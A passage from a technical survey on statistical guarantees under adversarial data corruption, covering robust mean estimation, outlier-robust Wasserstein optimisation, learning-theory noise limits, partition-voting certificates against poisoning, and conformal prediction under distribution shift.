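except with probability β, where C is a constant. Their variant uses half of the sample to find a lower and an upper cut-off. It then averages the other half after clipping, so that a value beyond a cut-off counts as the cut-off itself. The share of points outside each cut-off is

t = 8α + 24 log(4/β)/n

The proof first shows that the cut-offs are close to their intended values. The number of clean points above any fixed level is binomial, so it is far from its expected value only with exponentially small probability. The adversary can alter too few points to move a cut-off much further. By Chebyshev's inequality, a level exceeded by a share t of the clean points is at most about σ/√t from the mean, so the clipped values all lie in a range whose width is of that order.

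Both terms of the bound follow from this range. The adversary changes less than a fraction t of the clipped values, each by at most about σ/√t, so it shifts their average by at most about σ√t. Clipping the clean points introduces a bias of the same order. The remaining error is the random error in an average of bounded, independent values, and Bernstein's inequality shows that this is exponentially unlikely to be large. Since t is the sum of a budget term and a confidence term, its square root is at most the sum of the two square roots in the bound.

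Without clipping, finite variance alone does not guarantee that the failure probability of the ordinary average falls exponentially with n. For β = 0.001 and 1,000 clean samples, its best guaranteed error is of order σ/√(βn), which equals σ. The corresponding term for the trimmed mean is 0.083σ. Setting β = exp(−rn) turns this term into σ√r, so the trimmed mean can match the exponential failure rate of the HR guarantee, but only for one model or a short list of models fixed in advance.

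With σ = 0.5, α = 2 percent and β = 0.001, and leaving out C, the corruption term stays at 0.071 while the sampling term falls from 0.042 at 1,000 samples to 0.004 at 100,000. The two are equal when αn = log(1/β), which here means about 345 samples, or seven replaced points. Up to constants, an adversary who replaces fewer than seven points does no more harm than random sampling error could.

Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved a similar bound for the plain trimmed mean, with k equal to αn plus log(4/β), each rounded to a whole number. In this example, that means discarding 29 of the 1,000 points from each end. Catão, Resende and Orenstein (2025), in *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage*, proved the same kind of two-term bound without hard trimming, for a wide class of weightings. They start from a rough estimate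 such as the median and reduce the weight of points according to their distance from it.

### Why the square root stays

Suppose a model's loss is 5 on 1 percent of clean points and 0 on the rest. Its mean loss is 0.05, with a standard deviation just under 0.5. A sample of 1,000 points will contain about ten losses of 5, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2 percent. An adversary who can corrupt 2 percent of the sample can therefore nearly always replace every 5 with a zero. The learner then sees 1,000 zeros, as it would if the model never made an error, so a safe forecast from this sample has to be at least 0.05.

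Lugosi and Mendelson use a general form of this attack. For any σ, a distribution with standard deviation σ can concentrate a model's losses in a fraction of the data just small enough for the adversary to hide. Its mean is then uncertain by an amount proportional to σ√α, and no estimator can do better under a variance assumption alone.

Assuming lighter tails rules out such distributions. Replacing the top 2 percent of a normal distribution with average values lowers the mean by 0.048σ rather than 0.14σ, and for light tails in general the corruption term is of order σα√log(1/α). Oliveira and colleagues cover the cases in between. Their corruption term is ν_p × α^(1−1/p), where ν_p is the p-th root of the mean of |X − μ|^p and μ is the mean of X. With p = 2 this is σ√α. As p grows, the exponent approaches 1 and ν_p approaches the largest possible deviation, so the term becomes like α times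 the worst-case loss, as in the assumption-free bound, where the learner knows only the range.

The attack depends on being able to remove chosen points. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) contrasts this with additive contamination, where the missing clean points are a random selection. A forecaster who knows that the adversary can only add records also knows that the clean average is at most the observed average divided by 1 − α, apart from sampling error, because losses are never negative. An observed average of 0.200 gives an upper bound of 0.204, with no need for σ or a ceiling.

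### Comparison with the worst-case-loss term

The table gives the corruption term under each assumption for the earlier classifier with a logarithmic loss and a ceiling M of 6.9, assuming that σ is 0.5. Constants are set to 1.

| Budget α | No assumption, αM | Bounded variance, σ√α | Light tails, σα√log(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| 2% | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| 0.5% | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
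| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.001 |

The variance assumption halves the term at 2 percent corruption but more than doubles it at 0.1 percent. The term is the same with or without the assumption when α = (σ/M)², which is about 0.5 percent here. Below that, every loss the adversary hides could be 6.9 without the clean distribution exceeding its permitted variance, so the assumption does not rule out that case. Knowing σ would not help with an attack on 0.00016 percent of the training text, like the one on language models described earlier.

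Lugosi and Mendelson's explicit bound is 10σ√t. With 100,000 samples, α = 2 percent and β = 0.001, it equals 2.0, far worse than 0.138. Their theorem establishes how the error scales, but its constants are too large for a certificate.

For an upper forecast, a short argument gives a better constant, if we ignore sampling error. At least 1 − α of the observed points are clean. Their average is at most the CVaR, the average loss after leaving out the lowest fraction α. Restoring the hidden points can raise this average by at most σ√(α/(1−α)), so the forecast is

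CVaR + σ√(α/(1−α))

If the observed average is 0.2 and the lowest losses are close to zero, this comes to 0.204 + 0.071, or 0.275, compared with 0.338 from the assumption-free bound. But σ now has to bound the standard deviation of this model's loss. For a model chosen by training, the bound has to hold for every model that training might have produced.

### Outlier-robust Wasserstein optimisation

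A more common way to cover many models at once is to make the assumption about the data instead of the losses. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) does this for data that an adversary corrupts in two steps. First, the adversary shifts the clean points by at most ρ on average. Unlike the noise set N, this average limit allows a few points to move far if the others stay put. The adversary then replaces up to a fraction α of the points with arbitrary ones.

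The ordinary Wasserstein distance can't describe the second step, because one distant outlier can dominate it. In the earlier example with clean data 2, 4, 6 and 8 and observed data 2.1, 3.9, 6.1 and 50, the average move is 10.6, nearly all of it due to the last point. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) introduced the robust version, which lets the user freely change a fraction α of one distribution before measuring the distance. With α = 25 percent, the 50 can be changed to 8, and the distance falls to 0.075.

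The ambiguity set contains the distributions that are within robust distance ρ of the data and also belong to a family of well-behaved distributions, for example those with variance at most 1 in every direction. Training minimises the largest expected loss over this set. Nietert and colleagues bound the excess risk, which is the expected loss of the trained model minus that of the best possible model. If the best model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in the data, the excess risk is at most a constant times

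L × (ρ + √(dα))

where d is the dimension of the data. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in general. With L = 1, ρ = 0, α = 2 percent and d = 100, the expression is 1.4. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, k replaces d. Linear regression depends on one, the prediction error, so the figure drops to 0.14.

For computation, Nietert and colleagues replace the variance condition with a limit on the average squared distance from a centre, which they estimate with a trimmed mean in each coordinate. The new formula also uses a CVaR, but each point's inflated loss is first reduced by a penalty proportional to its squared distance from the centre. A distant outlier therefore tends to have one of the lowest scores, and the CVaR excludes it. The corruption bound has no such penalty, so the same outlier would keep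 its full weight there. In their regression experiments, with 10 percent of the data replaced by outliers, the method had a low excess risk whenever the assumed fraction of outliers was at least the true one.

The finite-sample version is much weaker than the HR guarantee in one respect, because it holds with probability 0.99 and requires ρ to include 100 times the expected Wasserstein distance between a clean sample and P. The factor of 100 comes from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds 100 times its mean at most 1 percent of the time. Reaching 0.999 in the same way would take a factor of 1,000. The expected distance shrinks like n^(−1/d), which is still 0.32 for 100,000 samples in ten dimensions, although Nietert and colleagues show that a much smaller ρ suffices under further conditions.

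### A robust average inside the training algorithm

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* treats data corruption and distribution shift separately. An adversary replaces a fraction α of the training data, and the test distribution may differ from P by a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ. The method covers models that depend on a weighted sum w·x of the inputs, with a convex loss that changes by at most ζ per unit change in that sum, such as regression with absolute errors or a support vector machine. The inputs must have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, but there is no restriction on the labels.

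For these losses, the expected loss under the worst test distribution within distance ρ of P is exactly the expected loss under P plus ρζ times the length of w. The learner can therefore drop the ambiguity set and minimise a penalised average loss, but must do so without knowing which points are genuine.

The algorithm alternates between updating the weights w and updating a list of slopes, one per training point, that measure how sensitive the loss is to the prediction at that point. Updating w requires only the average of slope times input, which the algorithm computes with a robust mean estimator instead of an ordinary average. Each corrupted point affects only its own slope, and the slopes are bounded, so the estimator's input contains the same small fraction of bad points at every step.

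In high dimensions, checking each point separately isn't enough. Clean points from a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions almost all lie about 100 from the centre. If 2 percent of the data sit together at one spot 100 from the centre, their distance isn't unusual, yet they move the mean by 2. They also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to nearly 200. The estimator finds the direction of greatest variance, reduces the weight of the points furthest out along it, and repeats. Its error is of order σ√α, with no factor for the dimension. The paper also describes how a simpler remedy, discarding the points with the highest current losses, could fail on such data. The first estimate is already shifted towards the outliers, so the discarded points tend to be clean ones on the opposite side.

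The trained model's worst-case test loss exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times σζ√α × ‖w*‖, where ‖w*‖ is the length of the best weight vector. This bound holds with probability 0.99 once n is of order d log(d)/α, for a fixed limit on the length of w.

This fixed probability seems to be a choice of presentation more than a real limit. The underlying theorem allows any failure probability τ if the sample grows by a multiple of log(1/τ)/α, so the failure probability can fall exponentially, with an exponent proportional to αn. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) gives a general reason for this. A deterministic algorithm that withstands an adversary with constant probability also succeeds with high probability on heavy-tailed data.

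The unspecified constant is a bigger obstacle for an auditor. The theorem guarantees that training came close to the best model, but it doesn't give a numerical upper bound on the expected loss.

### Can an assumption support a certificate?

Nietert and colleagues regard moment assumptions as necessary for any meaningful guarantee against outliers. The 2025 paper also argues that a method for contaminated data should reduce to ordinary robust statistics when the test distribution does not shift. The assumption-free corruption bound does not reduce in this way because it never discounts the highest losses. On this view, the bound allows for clean distributions that hardly ever occur, which makes both its forecasts and the models it produces worse.

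Bennouna and Van Parys, by contrast, make no structural assumption about P. A certificate is supposed to hold against an adversary who does the most harm possible. If it also requires that P has no rare disasters, it fails when P does have them, which is when the adversary has the most to hide.

The 2025 paper also criticises the outlier-robust Wasserstein method for reducing to the corruption bound when ρ is zero, and for giving an infinite worst case in a task as basic as estimating a mean. Both calculations omit the restriction to well-behaved distributions that Nietert and colleagues include in their definition, so neither is a valid objection to that definition. But they do show how much the method depends on the restriction. As the permitted variance grows, the penalty on distant points weakens, and so does the protection against outliers.

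In practice, one side is mostly defending a way to train models and the other a way to certify them. A false assumption used in training lowers accuracy somewhat, which a separate test may reveal, but one used in a certificate makes the certificate false. So it still makes sense to compromise as before by discounting outliers in training but reporting the assumption-free bound, unless something other than the corrupted data supports the value of σ.

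### Testing the assumption on corrupted data

Corrupted data can refute a claimed σ. Suppose the claimed σ is 0.5 and the adversary replaced at most 20 of 1,000 losses. We can sort the observed losses and find the 980 consecutive ones with the smallest variance. At least 980 of the observed losses are clean, so the variance of the original clean sample is at least 0.98 times this minimum. If those 980 losses have a standard deviation of 0.6, the clean sample's standard deviation is at least 0.59, so either the claimed σ or the limit of 20 replacements is probably wrong.

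The same data can't confirm the claim. If all 1,000 observed losses are close to zero, the clean sample may still have contained 20 losses of 6.9, which would make its standard deviation 6.9 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.97. Putting that value into σ√(α/(1−α)) gives 0.138, exactly α times the worst-case loss. A σ justified by the corrupted data alone therefore gives no improvement over the assumption-free bound.

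Confirming a bound on σ requires many records that the adversary could not touch. Suppose an auditor checks 500 random records against their originals and finds an average squared loss of 0.29, consistent with σ = 0.5 and a mean of 0.2. With the squared loss capped at 6.9², Chernoff's inequality shows with 99 percent confidence only that σ is at most 1.05. The resulting corruption term is about 0.15, slightly worse than the term obtained without assuming anything about σ. With 10,000 checked records, the limit on σ falls to 0.65 and the term to 0.09. But with that many checked records, the auditor could forecast the loss from them alone, without a corruption budget.

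Older data from a trusted source may make it easier to support a value of σ, if the auditor has reason to think that the distribution has not changed. Nietert and colleagues show that their method can match its risk bound when the user knows only the size of the shifts and either α or σ, up to constant factors. The user can also lower the loss ceiling, as described earlier, instead of assuming that high losses are rare. For example, giving every answer a probability of at least 1 percent reduces the assumption-free term at α = 2 percent from 0.138 to 0.092, and an auditor can verify this minimum by reading the code.

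## Guarantees on error rates, votes and prediction sets

The HR guarantee and the moment-based methods both concern an expected loss, but some users need a different kind of guarantee. Learning theory bounds how accurate a classifier can become if part of its training data is bad, which a designer may want to know before collecting any data. Partition voting addresses whether an attacker could have changed a particular decision, such as a bank's decision on a loan. Conformal prediction gives a range of answers that usually includes the right one, which may be enough for the bank.

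### The lowest error a learner can reach

Learning theory often assumes that some classifier in a known class is right on every clean data point. The learner doesn't know which one, and tries to find a classifier that disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of future data. (In this part ε is an error rate, not the radius of a noise set.)

Leslie Valiant introduced "malicious noise" in 1985. Each training sample independently has probability α of being open to corruption. The adversary can replace those samples with anything, but can't choose which ones they are. Theorists usually write this noise rate as η, but it is written as α here because it serves as the corruption budget.

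In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error of ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10 percent, that noise rate is about 9.1 percent.

A simplified version of the proof uses one email message that makes up a fraction ε of all mail, and two candidate classifiers that disagree only about whether this message is spam. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it inserts the message with the wrong label. The message then appears with the right label at frequency (1 − α)ε and with the wrong label at frequency α. These frequencies are equal when α = ε/(1 + ε), so the data look the same whichever candidate is right. Whatever label the learner picks, it is wrong on a fraction ε of the mail in one of the two cases. At higher noise rates, the adversary can behave honestly on some of its turns.

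Random label errors do far less harm. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that many efficient algorithms can still learn to any desired accuracy if each label flips with a fixed probability below one-half.

Learning takes more data as the gap Δ between the noise rate and its limit shrinks. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the necessary sample size as order ε/Δ² + V/Δ, where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The obvious strategy, choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the data, can need order Vε/Δ². With ε = 10 percent, Δ = 1 percentage point and V = 100, the two sample sizes are 11,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants.

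### When the adversary picks the samples

The HR guarantee allows an adversary who sees the clean sample before choosing which points to replace. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, studied nearly the same adversary, but with a random number of replacements that averages αn. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2α, and that any class with a finite VC dimension can be learned with error as close to 2α as desired, given enough data.

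Suppose α is 2 percent and the disputed message makes up 4 percent of all mail. The adversary relabels half of the message's copies, so the learner sees equal numbers of both labels. Whichever label the learner chooses may be wrong on 4 percent of all mail.

Choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest observed points achieves this limit, apart from sampling error. The right classifier disagrees with the sample only on replaced points, which make up at most 2 percent, so the chosen classifier also disagrees on at most 2 percent. Those disagreements may all be on clean points, and the chosen classifier may also be wrong on every clean point the adversary removed, which adds another 2 percent.

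For efficient algorithms, the adversary's power to pick samples can matter much more than this factor of two. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct classes, with uniformly distributed inputs, that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise. But if the adversary picks the samples, no efficient algorithm reaches 51 percent accuracy on these classes, even at a noise rate lower by any chosen constant factor. This gap closes, with only an increase in error, if the algorithm must work for every input distribution.

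### What a coin flip gains

Both limits assume that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a classifier that sometimes answers at random can do better. In the last example, flipping a coin on the disputed message gives an average error of 2 percent whichever label is right. Kearns and Li remark that all their results also hold for randomised classifiers, but this coin flip is a counterexample for the ε/(1 + ε) limit.

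Randomisation halves the best achievable error against malicious noise. Against an adversary who chooses which samples to corrupt, it lowers the error from 2α to 1.5α, or to α if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. If no single input is common, a randomised classifier can be made deterministic with little increase in error, so the 2α limit applies mainly to data in which some inputs recur often.

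To see why knowing the inputs helps, suppose messages A and B each make up 2 percent of clean mail, and the rest consists of many rare messages. The adversary deletes nearly every copy of A, gives the remaining few the wrong label, and replaces the deleted copies with wrongly labelled copies of B. Guessing B's label by coin flip adds 1 percentage point to the error rate. The learner also gets A wrong, because A now looks like any other rare message, and this adds 2 points. The total error is 3 percent, or 1.5α. A learner who knew how common A should be would notice that it was missing.

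Blanc's method for reaching α had no efficient implementation. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, supply one, provided the learner can call a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest disagreements on any given data set. The method estimates how much corruption each candidate classifier would imply. For a candidate c and a group of inputs, it computes

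(share of observed points that disagree with c or lie in the group) − (share of clean inputs in the group)

If c is the right classifier, the value is about zero on a large clean sample, and each example the adversary replaces raises it by at most 1/n. Suppose c disagrees with 3 percent of the observed labels, and a separate group of inputs makes up 6 percent of the observed sample but only 5 percent of clean inputs. The value is then 3 + 6 − 5 = 4 percent, so if c were right, the adversary must have replaced at least about 4 percent of the data.

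The algorithm then looks for a randomised classifier whose disagreement with each candidate is no greater than the corruption the candidate implies. One of the candidates is correct, and it implies corruption of at most about α, so the classifier's true error is also at most about α. The algorithm searches in rounds. In each round, it takes a weighted majority vote of the candidates, then shifts weight towards a candidate on which the votes so far have done badly. The final classifier answers with the vote from a randomly chosen round.

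The error is at most α + ε, except with probability β, given samples of these sizes up to a constant:

- (V + log(1/β))/ε² labelled points, which the adversary may have corrupted
- (V log(2/ε) + log(1/β))/ε⁴ unlabelled inputs, which must be clean

For linear classifiers on nine measurements, V is 10. If ε = 1 percent and β = 0.001, the learner needs about 170,000 labelled points and 6 billion clean inputs, ignoring the constant. The algorithm as written also runs for (300/ε)⁴ rounds, or about 8 × 10¹⁷. Nobody could run the procedure at this accuracy, so the theorem only shows what is possible in principle.

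Finding the linear classifier with the fewest disagreements is intractable in the worst case. Klivans and colleagues give a second algorithm that avoids this step when low-degree polynomials approximate the classifiers well. For linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, its running time is the number of measurements raised to a power of about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Learning well and reporting honestly

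These theorems bound the error rate before any data arrive. With α = 2 percent, the learner can guarantee an error of about 4 percent, because the theorems assume that some classifier in the class is perfect. The HR guarantee does not assume this, so its forecast is available only after the data arrive and could be 4 percent or 60 percent.

The argument for 2α extends to classes without a perfect member. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of b on clean data, its error rate on the observed sample is at most b + α. The classifier with the fewest observed errors does at least as well on that sample, and its error rate on clean data is at most α higher, so it is at most b + 2α. This guarantees that the chosen classifier is nearly as good as the best in the class, but the bound can still be high. If no linear classifier gets below 15 percent and α is 2 percent, the bound is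 19 percent. The value of b is also unknown to the learner.

The corruption bound replaces the unknown b with the observed error of the chosen classifier and adds α. Apart from sampling error, the bound for this classifier never exceeds b + 2α. If α is 2 percent, an observed error of 1 percent gives a bound of 3 percent, which is better than the 4 percent announced in advance. An observed error of 14 percent gives a bound of 16 percent, and the user learns that the assumption of a perfect classifier was wrong.

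For the randomised classifier, the two promises give different error rates. The coin flip on the disputed message gives an observed error of 2 percent, and the corruption bound raises this to 4 percent. The true error is 2 percent if one of the two candidates is right. Without that assumption, the adversary might have hidden errors on other messages, so a valid forecast has to allow for them. A learner can therefore achieve an error of 2 percent without being able to prove it from the data alone.

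### Certifying a prediction by vote

A model's average error rate can be low even if an attacker has changed the one prediction that matters. Partition voting, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020, protects individual predictions. It is one of the methods that Bennouna and colleagues compared with their own on CIFAR-10.

Each model trains on its own part of the data, so if the learner assigns records to parts by their position in the file, overwriting one record affects only one model. At worst, that model's vote switches from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. So the prediction can't change if the lead is more than twice the number of poisoned records. Training must be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, so that a model's vote changes only if its data change.

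Suppose 50,000 images are divided among 250 models, with 200 images each. On a new image, 150 models vote "cat", 90 vote "dog" and 10 vote for other labels. With 29 poisoned images, the worst result is 121 votes to 119, and "cat" still wins. With 30, there could be a tie. The certificate therefore covers 29 poisoned images, whatever the adversary put in them and however the data are distributed.

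Those 29 images are 0.058 percent of the training set. Two percent would be 1,000 images, but even a unanimous vote of 250 models is guaranteed to hold against only 124. Certifying any prediction against 1,000 poisoned images would take at least 2,001 models, each trained on about 25 images, which would probably perform poorly. Voting is better suited to an adversary who can corrupt a fixed number of records than to one who can corrupt a fixed share, because the certificate depends on the number of corrupted records.

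Some versions assign each record to a part by hashing its contents, so inserting or deleting a record does not move the others. Overwriting a record can then affect two parts, the one it leaves and the one it joins, and so counts twice toward the number of changes the certificate tolerates. In 2022, Wang and colleagues refined the method by letting the training sets overlap, which gives each model more data. A poisoned record can then reach several models, so the certificate must account for which models share which records.

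### From certified predictions to certified accuracy

The vote certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. The learner needs labelled test data to measure how often predictions are both stable and correct. For example, if the vote is correct and its lead exceeds 40 on 800 of 1,000 clean test images, the certified accuracy against 20 poisoned records is 80 percent.

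The test images are a random sample, so the rate on future images may be lower. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed rate exceeds the true rate by 5 percentage points or more is at most

exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²) = exp(−5), or about 0.7 percent

So the true certified accuracy is at least 75 percent, except with that probability. Chernoff's inequality gives a slightly better limit of 75.8 percent.

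Ordinary accuracy on the same images measures only the models already trained. The certified figure also covers every training set that differs from the present one in at most 20 records, even if an attacker chose the changes to target one particular image. If the present training set is poisoned, the certificate means that models trained on the clean data would have given the same answers.

A poisoned test set weakens the result. If the adversary may have replaced 20 of the 1,000 test images, all 20 could be among the 800 successes, so the clean sample may have had only 780 successes. At the same failure probability, the lower limit falls from 75 to 73 percent. With 100 replacements, it falls to 65 percent.

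Like any method that relies on a separate evaluation sample, this correction fails if the adversary saw all the data before the split, because the models may then depend on the clean test images. Blanc and colleagues note that the standard way to make a learner more reliable fails against such an adversary for the same reason, since it trains several classifiers and tests them on held-out data. They prove that a more elaborate procedure works. The sample size it needs grows only with log(1/β), where β is the failure probability, so β can still fall exponentially as the sample grows.

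### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any existing model. Suppose a model estimates the weight of parcels, and its owner wants ranges that contain the true weight 90 percent of the time. The owner collects a calibration sample of 999 parcels that the model was not trained on and records a score for each, here the size of the model's error. If the 900th smallest error is 2.0 kg, the range for a new parcel is the model's estimate plus or minus 2.0 kg.

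The proof uses only symmetry. If the new parcel comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The error therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case it is at most 2.0 kg. This holds even if the model predicts badly, though its ranges will then be wide.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when future data differ from the calibration sample by a limited corruption distance. It shows that a change in complicated data, such as images, can be reduced to a change in the scores, which are single numbers. Suppose up to 2 percent of future parcels may be of any kind, and small shifts may change the model's error on the rest by up to 0.1 kg. If 87 percent of errors on unshifted parcels are at most 1.9 kg, those errors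 stay within the old range of 2.0 kg after the small shifts. Subtracting the 2 percent that may be of any kind leaves 85 percent, so the range's coverage could drop from 90 to 85 percent.

The owner can restore it by applying the quantile bound described earlier, which raises the rank from 900 to 920 and adds 0.1 kg. *When Environments Shift* makes the same two adjustments. If the 920th smallest error is 2.2 kg, the new range is plus or minus 2.3 kg. For a neural network, the hard part may be showing that no allowed shift changes the score by more than 0.1, which requires the same kind of verification as bounding the inflated loss.

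Aolaritei and colleagues assume a clean calibration sample, but the same adjustments work if the adversary poisoned that sample and future data are clean. Suppose the adversary replaced at most 19 of the 999 parcels and changed the errors of the others by up to 0.1 kg. At least 900 of the 919 smallest observed errors then belong to genuine parcels. The 900th smallest clean error is therefore at most the 919th smallest observed error plus 0.1 kg, and using that figure keeps coverage at 90 percent or more. If future parcels may differ as well, the two allowances add up, and the figure becomes the 939th smallest observed error plus 0.2 kg.

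The fraction of data replaced has to be smaller than the permitted rate of misses. If the adversary can replace 2 percent of the data, no finite range can guarantee 99 percent coverage without further assumptions, because the adversary might have hidden all the largest errors. Coverage is also an average over all parcels, so if one kind makes up 5 percent of the total, the ranges could miss every parcel of that kind and still cover 90 percent overall.

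The 90 percent coverage is an average over both the calibration sample and the new parcel, so an unlucky calibration sample can give lower coverage. By Chernoff's inequality, the probability that true coverage is below 88 percent is at most 11 percent with 999 clean calibration points, and at most about two in a billion with 9,999. The probability bound for a shortfall of fixed size decays exponentially as the calibration sample grows, but the 90 percent average guarantee stays the same.

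### The guarantees compared

| | HR guarantee | Learning theory | Partition voting | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is promised** | The forecast is at least the true expected loss, for every model | Error close to 2α, or to α for a randomised classifier with known inputs | A particular prediction does not change | The set contains the right answer with a chosen average probability |
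| **Unit of corruption** | Share of training samples replaced, plus small shifts | Share of training samples replaced | Number of training records changed | Share of data replaced, plus small shifts in the score |
| **Main assumptions** | Independent clean draws, bounded loss and data space, margin in α and N | Independent clean draws, finite VC dimension, a perfect classifier in the class | Deterministic training | Calibration and future data from the same source before corruption |
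| **Where exponential decay enters** | Probability that the forecast is too low | Probability that learning misses its error target | Only in estimating certified accuracy from test data | Probability that coverage is well below its target |
| **Main cost** | Covering number, and a forecast that stays cautious | Hard computation, and a very large clean sample to reach α | Many models, each with little data | Separate calibration data, and larger sets |
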